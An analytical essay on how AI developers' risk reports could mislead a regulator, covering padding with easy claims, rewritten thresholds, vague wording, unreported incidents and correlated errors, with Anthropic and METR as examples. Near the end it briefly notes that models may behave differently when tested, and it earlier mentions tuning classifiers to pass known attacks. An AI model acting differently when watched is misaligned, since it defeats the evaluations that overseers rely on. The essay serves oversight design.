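A developer can also improve its record by adding easy claims. Suppose it makes 20 important claims with 95% confidence and three turn out false, a failure rate of 15%. It then adds 40 claims that are almost certain to come true, for example that a small, old model will still fail a virology test, and gives these 95% confidence too. If all 40 come true, it has three failures in 60, or 5%. It looks perfectly calibrated and can ask for a smaller adjustment, although its judgement on the 20 important claims is no better.

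Anthropic's safety goals are the nearest precedent, because the company sets them and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026, which was for the company to become better at finding ways around its weapons classifiers than all the outsiders it pays to look for them combined. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic judged in October 2026 that it had succeeded. It had only "moderate confidence" at the start, so this doesn't look like an easy target. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable". Such goals are sensible for motivating staff, but they are a poor measure of bias, because a company that chooses achievable goals will miss few of them however good or bad its judgement is.

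The body could look for claims that come true more often than the developer's stated confidence implies. This would take time, because 40 claims honestly made at 95% confidence would all come true about 13% of the time, and luck would become an unlikely explanation only after about 60 successes in a row. It would be better for the body to choose the claims itself, starting with those whose failure would change the risk estimate most. Its staff would then have to understand each developer's argument in detail, which requires more expertise and access.

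Even a well-chosen claim can come true for the wrong reason. Mowshowitz notes that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage that measure. For example, a developer could train its classifiers on the kinds of attack the official testers use, and the model would pass while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. A gap between results on announced and unannounced tests would reveal this, but the body would have to keep paying for new tests, because a developer can prepare for a test once it has seen it.

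### Redefining the danger

A risk report covers only the dangers it defines. If a developer narrows a definition, the estimate omits some of the risk, and multiplying the estimate to correct for bias doesn't add that risk back.

In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but a risk estimate based on the new standard would leave out some thefts that the old standard covered.

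Mowshowitz also finds it odd that Anthropic's August report doesn't treat cyberattacks as a main danger. Its section on misalignment excludes harm from sloppy code and honest mistakes, but Mowshowitz argues that recent failures at OpenAI did mostly incidental harm, including to the process for training models.

Serious incidents that fit none of the listed dangers would suggest that the list is too narrow. A regulator could set the list in law and add a category for all other dangers. But a list set in law goes out of date, and developers would find the risk from the extra category the hardest to estimate.

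### Rewriting thresholds

A developer can also move a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution.

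The change came a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR later used the unredacted report's figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The threshold is 2, so a small change in method could have determined whether the estimate reached it. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

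On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This is good evidence that a company won't always redefine a threshold to avoid an awkward result. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop when it crosses the threshold, and the policy describes the toughest measures as recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic can't commit to following alone. A rule that could block a release would give developers a stronger reason to redefine the threshold.

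Outsiders can spot a rewritten threshold by comparing the date of the change with the latest test results, if the developer publishes both. The body could require developers to assess models under both the old and new definitions for a year. That would duplicate work and might hold back a model because of a definition that everyone agrees is poor. Mowshowitz thinks companies should accept some such drawbacks, because a commitment is meant to settle the response in advance.

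### Retreating into vague language

Developers may stop publishing numbers once someone starts scoring their accuracy. Anthropic dropped one numerical standard for a different reason. Its first framework called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a danger threshold, but in October 2024 it replaced the number with a more general requirement because the science of testing was too immature to support confident predictions. Anthropic added that numerical predictions might become necessary in future.

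Verbal ratings make it harder to prove a developer wrong. If "moderate confidence" can mean anything from 50% to 80%, a developer that gives ten goals that rating and achieves six could be called either well calibrated or overconfident. Immature science is a fair reason to publish a wide numerical range, but not to avoid numbers altogether.

If developers switched from numerical to verbal estimates, the change would be easy to notice, since each report would contain fewer numerical claims than the last. The sample requirement discourages this switch by raising verbal ratings one band. The body that scores the claims could also assign a probability to each phrase before scoring it, for example by treating "unlikely" as 20%. But readers might mistake these figures for the developer's own calculations.

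### Leaving incidents unreported

A developer has a reason to keep incidents out of the record if they raise its adjustment. In the earlier near-miss example, leaving out the two most serious of the 30 incidents would have changed the estimate from one catastrophe in 8,800 years to one in 71,000 years.

A developer can get this result without hiding anything, simply by not looking for incidents. According to Casar's office, Anthropic began searching its test records for break-ins on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. No rule penalised Anthropic for what it found. Under a badly designed requirement, the search would have raised Anthropic's bias adjustment, while a company that never searched would have kept a clean record. Banks short of capital had a similar reason to under-report their risk.

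The body could estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing the developer's log with incidents that outsiders find independently. If outsiders find ten incidents and the log contains four of them, the log probably captures about 40% of all incidents. If the log has 20 entries, the total would then be about 50. The real number is probably higher, because outsiders and the developer both tend to find the most conspicuous incidents.

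Penalties for hiding incidents have to be large to work. If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in five, each one discovered must raise the adjustment more than five times as much as a reported incident for developers to be better off reporting. The body could go further and not count reported incidents, but it would lose the data it needs to set the adjustment. It could also treat any unmonitored use of a model as an incident, much as bank regulators count a day with missing figures as a failure. This would encourage developers to monitor all use, but would penalise a new product whose monitoring wasn't finished.

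Insiders could also reveal what a developer leaves out. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously and requires that at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report. Until July 2026, the policy promised the report to all staff with regular clearance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes that the law require outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators would see more than an annual reviewer does, but they would also see trade secrets and could become reluctant to criticise a company whose cooperation they depend on.

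### Too little useful evidence

Even an honestly kept record can mislead because the models have changed. Suppose developers underestimated risk by a factor of two for four generations of models and by a factor of six for the fifth. If each generation supplied the same number of results, the average multiplier would be 2.8, less than half the correction required for the newest models. Anthropic lists sudden changes in abilities or behaviour as a limitation of its analysis. Zinner reports that the company warned investors in October 2026 that it might not notice faster progress until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened. NASA's average Shuttle record was similarly misleading because it combined early and late flights.

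If the newest claims fail more often than older ones, the body should give recent results more weight. But the adjustment then relies on fewer results, so luck affects it more.

The record would also come from only a few companies. In a proposal for new laws, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies use similar methods and tests, so they may all make the same mistake. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent results a set of related ones is worth:

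effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If a record contains 400 claims and the correlation between any two is 0.1, it provides only about as much information as ten independent claims. Even with a correlation of 0.01, it provides only about as much as 80. European banks' default estimates had the same problem, because many borrowers default in the same recession.

If several companies have failures at about the same time, those failures may be correlated. The body could respond by moving the adjustment only part of the way towards the measured error until it has results from several generations of models. If the measured error is right, developers will spend years basing decisions on estimates that are still too low.

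Finally, models may behave differently when they are being tested, which would make even honest scores too favourable.

### Correcting too much

If the body multiplies estimates by 4 when the right figure is 1.5, it will block models whose true risk is between 38% of the limit and the limit. Some of those models might have helped doctors or people defending computer networks. The study of World Bank dams showed how a correction can stop projects worth more than the losses it prevents.

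Developers sometimes choose to delay releases for safety. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An excessive multiplier would impose a similar delay on developers whose safeguards were already adequate.

Anthropic's policy also warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. A company that wants to keep releasing models has an interest in making this argument, but the argument applies to any requirement that covers only some countries. The more the adjustment exceeds the real error, the greater the advantage it gives to developers in countries without the requirement.

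People could also learn to ignore warnings if there are too many. Suppose a developer releases a model with a debiased risk estimate of 1 in 25,000 a year, twice the limit. Even if the estimate is right, the first year will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe. An accurate warning will therefore look as mistaken to the public as an exaggerated one, and ministers may start granting exemptions routinely.

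A rising number of exemptions could mean that the adjustment is too large, or just that developers are lobbying well. To find out which, the body could test blocked models with a small group of vetted users and lower the multiplier if the predicted failures didn't occur. It would need to pay for tests of models that earn little money, and even limited access would carry some risk.

### Trusting the corrected figure too much

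An official correction can make developers less careful. Suppose a developer has a risk limit of 1 in 50,000 but releases a model only if the estimate is below 1 in 500,000, because it knows its estimates are unreliable. A regulator then requires it to multiply its estimates by 4. The developer decides that this is enough of a correction, drops its own margin, and releases any model with an unadjusted estimate below 1 in 200,000. It follows the new rule but now accepts up to two and a half times as much estimated risk as before.

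The correction also can't fix errors in the evidence behind an estimate. When METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". If a developer multiplied an estimate based on that survey by an official factor, the result would look more rigorous but would still contain the mistake. Cantarelli and colleagues mention a related criticism of reference class forecasting, that it focuses on the size of past overruns at the expense of their causes. A developer that can apply a multiplier may put less effort into finding out why its safeguards failed.

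A required bias adjustment could make people less careful because they believe the estimate has already been corrected. The nearest precedent is Denmark's railway signalling programme, whose managers spent the whole reserve even though the budget had been set by reference class forecasting. A profile of Tim Neerup Themsen, the Copenhagen Business School researcher who studied the programme, describes his work on how risk-management tools can create "a false sense of security". The Danish case doesn't show that anyone relaxed because of the corrected budget, so the danger is plausible but not well documented.

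It would be a bad sign if officials quoted the debiased figure without its range or the list of uncorrected parts. Regulators could require all three to appear together and tell developers to keep a separate safety margin. The answer would then be less decisive, since a range can extend to both sides of the limit, as it did in the invented release.

### Which failures matter most?

The table ranks the failures by how likely they are and how hard they would be to detect, assuming that a high estimate can block a release. The rankings are judgements based on the precedents above.

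| Failure | Likelihood (1 = most likely) | Detection (1 = hardest) | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | 1 | 8 | Models change quickly, but recent failures reveal the problem |
| Vague language | 2 | 11 | Already common, and visible in every report |
| Correlated errors | 3 | 6 | Few developers, and patterns take years to appear |
| Unreported incidents | 4 | 3 | Developers already miss some, and outsiders see few |
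| Easy claims | 5 | 7 | Cheap to add, but the body can examine them |
| False assurance | 6 | 5 | A single number is tempting, and lost caution is hard to measure |
| Rewritten thresholds | 7 | 10 | Anthropic has revised several, but publishes the changes |
| Shaved figures that nobody can score | 8 | 1 | Strong motive but mixed precedents, and no outcome to check |
| Different behaviour in tests | 9 | 2 | Depends on the model, and can mislead every test |
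| Overcorrection | 10 | 4 | Known errors mostly point the other way, and blocked models leave little evidence |
| Narrowed dangers | 11 | 9 | A regulator can fix the list, and changes are public |

Unreported incidents deserve the most attention because they are fairly likely and hard to detect. Vague language is more likely, but a regulator can see it and object. Shaved figures rank lower for likelihood only because the precedents are mixed, and they would rank higher if penalties for exceeding the limit became severe. The body should spend more of its budget on searching for incidents and checking unscored figures than on reviewing the wording of reports.
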